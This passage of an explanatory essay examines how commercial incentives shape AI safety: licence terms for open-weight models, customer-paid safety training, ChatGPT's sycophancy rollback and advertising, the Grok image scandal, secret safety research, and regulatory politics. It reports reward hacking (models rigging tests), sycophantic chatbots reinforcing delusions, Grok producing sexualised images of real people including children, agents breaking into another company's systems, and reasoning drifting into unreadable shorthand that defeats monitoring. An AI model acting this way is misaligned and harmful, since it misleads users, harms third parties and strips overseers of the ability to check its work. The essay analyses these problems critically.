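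Meta uses the same $20 million figure for Muse Spark Open. Its announcement mentioned only "limited commercial terms", but *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue has passed that amount over twelve months. Developers of any size can adapt the model or build it into their own software without paying a fee. Meta's earlier licences had a different target. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* required a company to request permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users, which exempted almost everyone except a few technology giants.

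Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, set a much higher threshold for GLM-5.3. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes a clause under which hosts whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over twelve months must pass Z.ai's "security review" before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review involves. noze's *GLM-5.3* adds that the clause exempts services that merely pass requests to another host and products that build the model into particular features. For nearly everyone else, the terms are close to the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

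| Model | Who needs permission | Threshold | What the developer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Any company | 700 million monthly users | A licence from Meta |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts | $20 million revenue in 12 months | An agreement with Moonshot |
| Muse Spark Open | Hosts | $20 million revenue in 12 months | An agreement with Meta |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosts | $10 billion revenue in 12 months | Passing Z.ai's security review |

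Unlike the other clauses, Z.ai's doesn't mention money. Z.ai might use the review to bargain for payment, or it might want to know how a large cloud company would protect the model. But if the purpose is to prevent misuse, Z.ai is reviewing the wrong companies, because a business with $10 billion of revenue is among the least likely to sell access to criminals, and criminals can download the weights themselves. The model's page on the download site Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3* (2026), recorded 442,064 downloads and didn't require users to request access first.

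Those weights are worrying. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming software flaws, slightly above Claude Mythos 5. At exploiting hardened software, it scored 54.4% against Mythos 5's 78.0%. Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. That may have helped, but the licence does nothing to slow an attacker now.

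The investor Tunguz lists Z.ai's review alongside the restrictions on Mythos 5 as examples of companies closing off their best models. The comparison is misleading because Anthropic can refuse to run Mythos 5 for a customer it distrusts, while Z.ai can only sue a company for using files the company already has.

Meta's licence goes a little further and forbids military uses and uses in critical infrastructure. Mixpeek, which sells search software, also says that Hugging Face gates the download. Users of that site must generally log in and accept the developer's terms to get gated files. Meta might therefore learn a user's email address, but it would learn nothing about someone who got the files from a friend.

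These licences may even lead companies to publish more dangerous models. In the earlier example, a company would lose $50 million a year by publishing its best model. If it could collect $60 million a year from hosts, it would instead gain $10 million a year by publishing and would no longer have a commercial reason to wait. The expected harm to outsiders would still be $300 million.

Some developers appear to be combining wider release with stricter terms. Alibaba kept its largest model closed in 2025 but has since begun publishing its biggest Qwen models, and Brand and Lambert report that the newest came with a custom licence. In early September 2026, they also reported that Meta had switched to a standard permissive licence, but five weeks later Meta wrote its own licence for the much larger Muse Spark Open. Neither case proves that the prospect of fees caused the release, and Meta had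 other reasons to publish.

Hosts would be a sensible place to look for misuse, because a criminal who can't afford to run Kimi K3 has to rent it from one. An agreement with Moonshot could require a host to check its customers as well as share its revenue. But the threshold exempts the smallest hosts, which probably have the least money for monitoring, so a criminal would have good reason to choose one. A criminal who can afford two powerful desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open without a host.

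## Safety that customers pay for

Identity checks and licences limit who can use a model, but business customers also want it to make few expensive mistakes, whoever is using it. If a travel agency's chatbot wrongly promises a refund, the agency may have to pay it or lose the traveller to a competitor. The agency will pay more for a model that makes fewer of these mistakes, and the AI company can spend some of that money on safety training.

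Safer models are often more useful. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives the example of methods that reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. A programming model might rig the tests instead of fixing the program. Training that reduces this behavior helps both customers, who want programs that work, and the public, which wants powerful models to do what people actually ask.

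### How much safety a business will buy

Tsoy calculates how much safety training such customers would pay for. The AI company first decides how much safety training to give its model. Its clients are competing businesses that bear the cost of accidents. Each client then bargains with the company over a fee, decides how much training to add with its own data, and competes with the other clients for sales.

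More training data prevents more accidents, but each addition helps less than the one before. A client therefore stops when the next unit of training would cost as much as it saves. That happens at

*k* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*))

where

- *k* is the total safety training that the client wants its model to have, including any that the provider has already done
- *β* is how quickly accidents decline as training increases (if *β* is 1, doubling the training halves the accidents that training can prevent)
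- *b* is what those accidents add to the cost of each sale when the model has only one unit of training
- *A* is how much profit the client loses for each dollar added to the cost of a sale
- *λ* is the price of one more unit of training.

Suppose *β* is 1 and *bA*/*λ* is 100. The client then wants 10 units, the square root of 100. If a unit costs $1, the client spends $10 on training and loses $10 to accidents, for a total of $20. With either 5 or 20 units, the total would be $25.

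Suppose accidents become a quarter as costly to the client, perhaps because the agencies have rewritten their terms so that travellers bear most of the losses. *bA*/*λ* falls to 25, and the client wants only 5 units. It now spends $5 on training and loses $5 to accidents, so it is $10 better off. But its chatbot makes twice as many mistakes, and travellers pay for a larger share of each one. The incentive has reversed even though neither the model nor the danger has changed. If *β* were 3, the same change would reduce training by only 29%, but accidents would nearly triple because they would respond more strongly to training.

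Competition among the clients encourages each agency to invest more, because a safer agency can win customers from the others. But as the number of agencies grows, each has fewer sales and less profit to protect, and *k* falls.

### Why the provider may do too little

If a client wants 10 units of safety training and gets the equivalent of 4 from the provider's work, it adds only 6. Having the provider do more would often be cheaper, because its training helps every client at once. However, the provider has to bargain for its share of what the clients gain.

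The table applies Tsoy's formulas to an invented case. A unit of training costs $1 for everyone, and the clients pay flat subscriptions. The provider's data suit each client's work less well than the client's own data, so 16 units from the provider are worth only 4 to a client, and 64 units are worth 8.

| Clients | Provider's share of their gains | Provider's training | Worth to each client | Each client adds | Total for each client |
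|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Half | 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 16 | All | 64 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 64 | Half | 137 | 11.7 | 0 | 11.7 |
| 64 | All | 217 | 14.7 | 0 | 14.7 |

With 16 clients, the provider's low investment wastes money but causes no extra accidents, because each client makes up the difference. Together, the clients would save $16 if the provider did 64 units of training instead of 16. They would be willing to pay it to do so, but each client negotiates separately and nobody arranges a joint payment. With 64 clients, the provider already does more training than any client would pay for alone, so the clients add none and the provider's low investment does reduce safety.

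In Tsoy's model, a provider also invests more when clients pay for a subscription than when they pay by the token. Charging by the token makes clients use the AI less, which leaves smaller gains to share. This finding is slightly discouraging because AI companies usually charge by the token for API access.

A free rival harms safety less here than in the earlier example of identity checks. The rival gives clients a better alternative, so they negotiate a lower fee, but they still value each safety improvement as much as before. The provider therefore keeps investing the same amount in safety until the fee no longer covers its costs and it leaves the market. This result assumes, among other simplifications, that no client can use AI to drive the others out of business.

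Moving some of the clients' existing legal liability to the provider doesn't help either, because the provider raises its fee by the amount it expects to pay and everyone invests as before. Liability for harm that nobody currently pays for does increase investment, as long as training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise it mainly reduces profits, which leaves less money for safety.

Tsoy's results apply to everyday errors, not to catastrophes. The kinds of training that reduce these errors can also teach a model to refuse to help with crimes. But a travel agency will pay for such refusals only as far as its own losses justify, and it would bear almost none of the damage from an attack on a power grid.

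### The flattering chatbot

A business notices bad advice when it has to pay for the consequences, but someone who talks to a chatbot for companionship may enjoy the behaviour that harms them. An AI company whose income depends on how many people keep coming back can profit from that behaviour.

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. It also encouraged some people's anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes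 that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI had relied on users' preferences for some time. According to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT asked people millions of times a day which of two answers they preferred, and engineers kept training on the results despite warnings from some staff. Heavy use of this training made early versions of GPT-4o more popular but hardly improved their results on internal tests of science or reasoning.

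*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that some employees noticed a problem before the April release. In a trial with a small number of users, people preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to praise users and keep them talking. But OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The team had only its impressions to weigh against the favorable trial results, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

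Users prompted the correction by complaining at once about ChatGPT's absurd praise, such as its praise for the business potential of a "soggy cereal cafe". OpenAI completed the release on Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI used it anyway because it didn't want to lose the version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

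OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block future releases that behaved badly, even if users liked them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but a lonely person who depends on a chatbot may report being satisfied for months.

The more serious harm took longer to correct, because the people affected often didn't recognise it. Users will complain about praise they can see is undeserved, but someone whose chatbot supports a delusion may feel finally understood. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how many people would have become ill anyway. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts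 Institute of Technology found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users, but unhappiness may also lead people to use chatbots more.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. OpenAI had been working on such improvements since at least June, after research, press reports and worrying emails from users. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before he took his own life, sued the company. The lawsuit can't have caused the earlier work, but it added pressure for later changes, including alerts to parents and better recognition of distress.

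Then the safer model ran into commercial trouble. Some users called it cold and said they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. Customers can now choose a friendlier or quirkier personality.

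This put OpenAI under strong pressure to reverse course, but the evidence doesn't show that it gave up its protections for people in crisis. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 even though some devoted users disliked the extra guardrails in its replacement. The decision risked fairly little business, since only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the old model every day.

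### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American users early in 2026. They appear in the free version and the cheap Go subscription, but not in the more expensive plans or business plans. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that the company would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It also said that in the first tests it would not show advertisements to users it believed were under 18, or near conversations about subjects such as mental health and politics.

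Within six weeks, OpenAI's advertisements were bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). By the end of August the rate was $1 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts it at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, a peak that may not last. OpenAI expected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so most of its income still came from other sources.

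OpenAI has a good commercial reason to keep advertisers from buying favourable answers. Many people would stop trusting ChatGPT if they learned that advertisers could do this, and some of those people pay for subscriptions or choose software for their employers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the company uses one system to select advertisements and another to write replies.

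This separation doesn't determine what OpenAI rewards when it trains the model. Daily visits give the company more chances to show advertisements, even if no advertiser influences what the chatbot writes. OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still train the model to bring people back daily. Daily return was one of the measures that favoured the flattering update in 2025. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company watches whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

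The way advertisers pay also affects which conversations are profitable. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that in most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or aim for a result such as a purchase. OpenAI gains little from advertisers when someone talks about loneliness all night and buys nothing. It gains more from someone who returns often and mentions holidays, shoes and software, so it has more incentive to encourage frequent visits and conversations about shopping than long conversations.

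OpenAI (2026) wrote in March that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is mildly reassuring, but users also liked the April 2025 update in trials. Better evidence would come from comparing answers to the same questions for users who see advertisements and users who don't, and from checking whether OpenAI's training rewards return visits.

Suppose a more flattering version of a chatbot would bring in an extra $40 million a year from advertising and do $100 million of harm to its users. If courts make the company pay for $15 million of that harm, it gains $25 million by releasing the new version. If they make it pay for half, releasing the new version would lose $10 million, so the company keeps the old one. Competition might not help, because a rival with a less flattering chatbot would lose some of the users who cannot see the harm.

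### Companion chatbots and Grok

OpenAI knew about the dangers of emotional dependence long before it released ChatGPT. In 2020 its staff debated whether to let Replika, an app that offers artificial friends, use its models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users fell in love with their companions and were distraught when the app began charging for erotic messages. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its models for adult content. In 2025, while competing for daily users of its own chatbot, it announced plans to allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI had lost much less business by restricting other companies' apps than it would by restricting ChatGPT.

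Character.AI's whole business depended on companionship. Its customers, many of them teenagers, talked to invented characters. Several families sued, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to mental health crises and suicides, including the family of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died in February 2024. The company announced new safety features only after families had begun legal action, and later agreed to settle several of the cases. Late in 2025, with regulators also asking questions, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

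Courts and regulators prompted the changes at Character.AI. But lawsuits put less pressure on a company that is short of money, since it might never be able to pay a family most of a large award.

The Grok scandal is the clearest case of a company removing safeguards to attract users. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network, X. In mid-2025 it lagged behind ChatGPT in Apple's app charts, and Musk pressed employees to increase its use, according to sources cited by The Independent. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that he championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. Former employees said xAI released sexualised companions, loosened restrictions on sexual material and ignored internal warnings about legal and ethical risks.

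In late December users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results on X. Using a sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Most of the people pictured were not using Grok themselves, so their suffering did not reduce demand for it.

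Use of both products increased during the scandal. According to The New York Times (2026), X's head of product said that a four-day surge in early January had produced the highest engagement in the network's history, although he didn't mention the images. Big Technology found that daily downloads of the Grok app rose from about 500,000 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January. Some of this growth may have had other causes, but xAI wasn't losing users fast enough to need a correction.

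The pressure came from governments. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and xAI announced technical measures to limit the images. It also restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Critics said this made money from the abuse, though payment does help investigators identify the customer. In February 2026, French authorities searched X's offices in Paris. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) contrasts such action by America's allies with Washington, which mostly did not intervene.

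None of these corrections began with a fall in sales. When users noticed flattery, their complaints led to a correction within days. Harm that users didn't recognise, or that fell on other people, continued until researchers, journalists, courts or regulators intervened. At OpenAI, the fear of losing users later worked against such corrections.

### Secret research and readable reasoning

Even when customers pay for safety, a company has a reason to keep its safety methods secret. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls this "safety hoarding". If only one company knows how to stop a model from rigging its tests, that company can charge businesses more. Suppose this advantage is worth $20 million a year, and publishing the method would prevent $100 million of harm from competitors' models. A company that cares only about profit will keep the method secret. It might also hold a method back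 until the law sets a stricter standard that its competitors would struggle to meet, or hide a method it considers too expensive so that nobody can criticise the company for not using it.

According to the article, leading companies almost certainly keep some safety research to themselves, but their reasons are much less clear. The article cites Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. He was mainly describing practical work on problems such as abuse and self-harm, and some of that work might not be original enough for a research paper. Another former employee, Steven Adler, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to the most extreme risks, while Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company did publish most of its research on those risks. The Financial Times reported that Google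 DeepMind had a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. Anthropic's researchers said they were generally free to publish but weighed the benefits against the effort.

Companies also have good reasons for secrecy. Describing a successful attack on a model that is already on sale would help criminals, and some safety methods also make models more capable. The best evidence for a commercial motive comes from the self-driving car industry, where Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that manufacturers were reluctant to share crash data partly because they regarded knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But the published description of the agreement doesn't appear to include methods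 for making models safer, which a company would most want to keep to itself.

Some safety is a by-product of methods that developers use to get better results. Developers have models write working notes in ordinary language mainly because this improves the answers, but they can also check the notes for signs of deception or cheating. If a model could reason equally well and more cheaply in strings of numbers that nobody can read, a company would save money by switching but lose a useful way to monitor the model. The same loss could happen gradually if training rewarded shorter notes until they became a shorthand that people couldn't read. A company that cared only about profit would keep the reasoning readable only if that was worth more than the savings, for example because business customers insisted on being able to check how a model had reached a decision.

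## When companies support regulation that suits them

A company can profit from a safety rule it must obey, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for safety audits costing $20 million a year. A large company can afford them. A small competitor that makes $15 million a year in profit can't, so it closes. Its former customers then pay $25 million a year more for AI, and the large company earns an extra $30 million from them. After paying for its audits, the large company is $10 million a year better off.

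The law is well worth having if the audits prevent $100 million of harm to outsiders each year, but it does more harm than good if they prevent only $20 million. The large company gains $10 million either way, so legislators can't tell from its support whether the law does more good than harm.

Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after an alliance that Bruce Yandle described in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the closures shut down their competition. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government, and was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules.

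Critics of AI companies usually speak of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators meant to protect the public end up serving the industry. But although bootleggers profited from the restrictions on alcohol sales that Baptists supported on moral grounds, those profits don't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. An AI company can also be both Baptist and bootlegger, if it sincerely fears a danger and sells the product that a rule against that danger would favour.

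### OpenAI's changing position on government approval

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate to regulate companies like his. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he proposed an agency that would license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw those licences. Before release, a model would have to pass specific tests, such as one for whether it could copy itself onto outside computers, and independent experts would check the results. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence, Altman replied, "We've been calling for this."

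Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a law shouldn't hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source models, which counts against the idea that he wanted to drive out small competitors. But he also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for much more powerful future systems, and that the models of 2023 didn't need them. So OpenAI was asking for a rule that might not have cost it anything for years.

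Two years later, at another Senate hearing, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful a "heavy-handed" system of prior approval would be. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He did not think the government's standards agency needed to set standards for AI, although he said it could help. He told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of rules going too far.

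Cruz had asked about a clumsy, European-style system, and someone can consistently oppose that and support a narrow licence. Still, the tests in Altman's 2023 plan were a form of prior approval. He had argued then that licences would become more necessary as models became more powerful, and by 2025 they were much more powerful, so his view of the danger can't easily explain the change. Altman explained it by saying he had learned more about how the world works. The politics had also changed. The new Trump administration wanted fewer rules, and senators of both parties were worried about losing to China. A company that wanted the government's help with data centres and energy had good reason to sound less enthusiastic about regulation.

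In June 2026 Altman still opposed compulsory approval. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked lawmakers to pay for more government testing and more scientists to do it, but to reject any requirement for permission before a release. The same week, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on laws that several states had already passed. In return, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety. OpenAI would then have one set of rules, and no state could impose stricter ones. Mowshowitz thought this might be an acceptable bargain if the details were good.

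By September OpenAI was asking for more regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and reports of serious incidents. He also endorsed four California bills, acknowledging that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and said the company had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI's capabilities. He did not revive the proposal for a licensing agency. A few days later he backed parts of a bill in Congress that would require outside audits, the first time OpenAI had supported such a federal mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was also the company most supportive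 of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, where Altman had earlier called prior approval disastrous.

Lehane's explanation is plausible, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer. But the incidents also made regulation more likely whatever OpenAI said, which gave it a reason to help write the rules. OpenAI was already subject to state laws, so a similar federal law would add little to its costs. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may well prefer a predictable national law to a series of unexpected state laws.

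The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) objects that well-resourced developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. Lehane had partly answered this by saying the rules should cover only the "handful" of laboratories with the most capable systems. That would protect a startup making a modest model, but it would do less for a company about to reach the frontier, which would have to meet all the requirements just as it became a serious competitor.

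That OpenAI already follows a practice is a weak objection to making it compulsory. OpenAI says it now monitors all of its Astra model's activity, including the model's reasoning. If monitoring became expensive or slowed the company down, a law might be the only reason OpenAI continued it. The objection is stronger if Congress treats today's practices as the most it will ever require.

### Open weights and the charge of regulatory capture

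In July 2026, after the success of Kimi K3, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who said that extra scrutiny of such models could amount to regulatory capture, Axios reported. In their view, rules intended to improve safety could protect the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models. Vice President JD Vance had raised the same suspicion in February 2025. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, the government should ask whom they benefit, according to Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*

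Amodei replied that nobody can withdraw or repair a model once its weights are public. That would be true even if Anthropic earned nothing from closed models, so pointing to its profits doesn't refute the argument. But the argument supports restricting only models that could do serious harm. A rule that also made it expensive to publish harmless models would help Anthropic but be hard to defend on safety grounds.

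The two companies soon became less aligned. Twenty-five companies and organisations published a letter defending open weights on 24 July. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the first signatories. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not. The letter eventually had 235 signatories. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) thought it was clearly meant to discourage the government from banning or limiting open models.

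Most of the signatories had commercial reasons to sign. 吕 (2026) explains these reasons in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Nvidia, whose chip sales benefit from free models, had announced plans in March to spend $26 billion on open models over five years. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it also rents out computers to run open models and doesn't want to depend on one supplier. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that can't afford to train a large model themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, were seeking valuations close to $1 trillion, based largely on the high prices they could charge for closed models.

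The article took OpenAI's absence from the letter as a sign that the company was protecting those prices. OpenAI then signed within days, though its commercial interests hadn't changed. Signing required very little of OpenAI, since the letter didn't oblige anyone to publish a model. The text on Microsoft's website also includes the statement that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns", so OpenAI could sign it and still complain about distillation.

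Harrison's earlier attempt to match companies' positions to their interests had a similar problem. In 2025 he explained why Microsoft's investments led it to favour closed models, but by July 2026 Microsoft was organising the letter for open ones. Someone who already knows a company's position can nearly always find an interest that explains it. The explanation is worth more if it predicts what the company will do next, or if the company gives up something valuable for its position.

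At the state level, Anthropic did take a position that could work against its own interests. It endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. Axios reports that OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those provisions. By September, though, OpenAI said it supported independent audits in Massachusetts. The stronger bill would have bound Anthropic as well as its rivals, so supporting it is better evidence of sincerity than warning about models that Anthropic doesn't make.

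Even sincere companies may be the wrong ones to decide who can work on the best AI models. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the AI companies Databricks and Perplexity, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he objects that a few private companies are making that decision. He cites an Anthropic policy that could secretly make its model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticized it. Konwinski complains that the company, whatever its intentions, assumed it was entitled to make such a decision.

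### Meta's opposite position

Meta signed the open-weights letter, and its public arguments fit its interests as closely as Anthropic's do. In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, so their success would give institutions more power over individuals. Meta makes most of its money from services that individuals use. ABC News reported that Zuckerberg also defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta was behind its main rivals at the time, so it had more to learn from their models than they had from Meta's.

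Meta hadn't always applied that principle to itself. Its licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited developers from using the models' outputs to improve other language models, and it relaxed the prohibition only with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Zuckerberg may have changed his mind since, and the principle may be right in any case. But if Meta takes the lead, it will have a commercial reason to restore the prohibition.

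### Political spending

AI companies and their leaders also pay to influence elections. The largest new group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which means it may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding, and it campaigns against state AI rules. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the group had pledged $5 million for Florida's governor's race.

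Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier safety. OpenAI lists that act among the laws it has supported, so Brockman, its president, was helping to pay for a campaign against the sponsor of a law the company says it supported. The money was his own, and executives can disagree with their company's official policy. But a legislator who wants to know how OpenAI's leaders feel about state regulation should look at their donations as well as the company's blog posts.

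The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta, which has its own super PACs, was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections to help politicians friendly to the AI industry. The same month, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

These sums are small compared with what the companies could gain or lose. If a law would cost a company $1 billion, spending $20 million to oppose it is worthwhile if that reduces its chance of passing by more than two percentage points. The same law might bring the public $3 billion of benefits, but spread over 300 million people that is only $10 each, and hardly anyone will donate to a campaign to protect $10. Safety advocates therefore have a reason to welcome money from a company that shares their aims, but also to worry about what happens to a campaign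 that depends on that money if the company's interests change.

### Why agreeing to slow down is legally risky

In 2026, the leaders of several AI companies said publicly that the industry might need to slow down. On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), alleging that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

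Customers have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. Suppose two companies agree to release their next models six months late. Each saves $500 million by not rushing development, and customers lose $800 million by waiting longer for better models. The companies also use the time to fix faults that would have done $3 billion of harm. The public gains a great deal. But the companies would save the same $1 billion even if the new models had no faults and the delay protected nobody.

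American law therefore treats agreements among competitors harshly. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement to fix prices or limit output without considering whether it did any good. Customers who sue and win can collect three times their losses. A safety motive may not protect an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court replied that companies can't legally defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

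The subscribers will still have to prove an agreement. A company may slow down on its own, even if it hopes that others will follow, and similar public statements are not enough to show a conspiracy. Three days before the lawsuit, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman had said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. That is legally much safer than a joint promise, but much more expensive if competitors use the time to take OpenAI's customers.

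Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law that would slow them all down. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since the 1960s, even when the companies' purpose is to hurt their competitors. So AI companies can jointly ask Congress to delay every new model by six months, but could face ruinous damages if they agreed to the same delay among themselves. The distinction makes some sense, because Congress can reject a delay that only protects profits.

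The industry-led standards that Lehane wants fall between these two cases. Companies can usually agree on how to test a model or report an accident. But in the 1980s a maker of steel conduit, the pipes that protect electrical wires, helped fill a standards meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic conduit. They claimed to be worried about fire safety. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the protection for lobbying didn't cover this, even though many local governments routinely turned the standards into law.

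Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety without antitrust risk. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobbying group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

Much useful cooperation, such as sharing information about a new kind of attack, is probably legal without an antitrust exemption. An exemption may also outlast its purpose. Congress exempted insurers from much of antitrust law in 1945 and took about 75 years to narrow that exemption for health insurance. Guidance is easier to change. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a particular plan, but its answer doesn't stop customers from suing. Guidance would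 probably not be enough for companies to agree on an actual delay. A waiver limited to such agreements, with a government official present and an expiry date, would carry less risk of abuse than a general exemption for "safety".

### Two questions to ask about a rule

When a company supports a rule that suits it, legislators can ask whether the rule would be worth having if the company gained nothing from it. In the audit example, they would leave out the $30 million that the large company earns from its rival's customers. The remaining costs come to $60 million, so the audits are worth having if they prevent $100 million of harm but not if they prevent $20 million.

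Legislators can also test whether the company would support the rule if it bound that company most. They can propose an amendment that removes the company's advantage and see whether its lobbyists still support the bill. If the small developer's models are too weak to need auditing, exempting small developers would keep all of the protection, but the large company would lose $20 million a year from the law instead of gaining $10 million.

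| Proposal and supporters | Worth having if they gained nothing? | Would they back it if it bound them most? |
|---|---|---|
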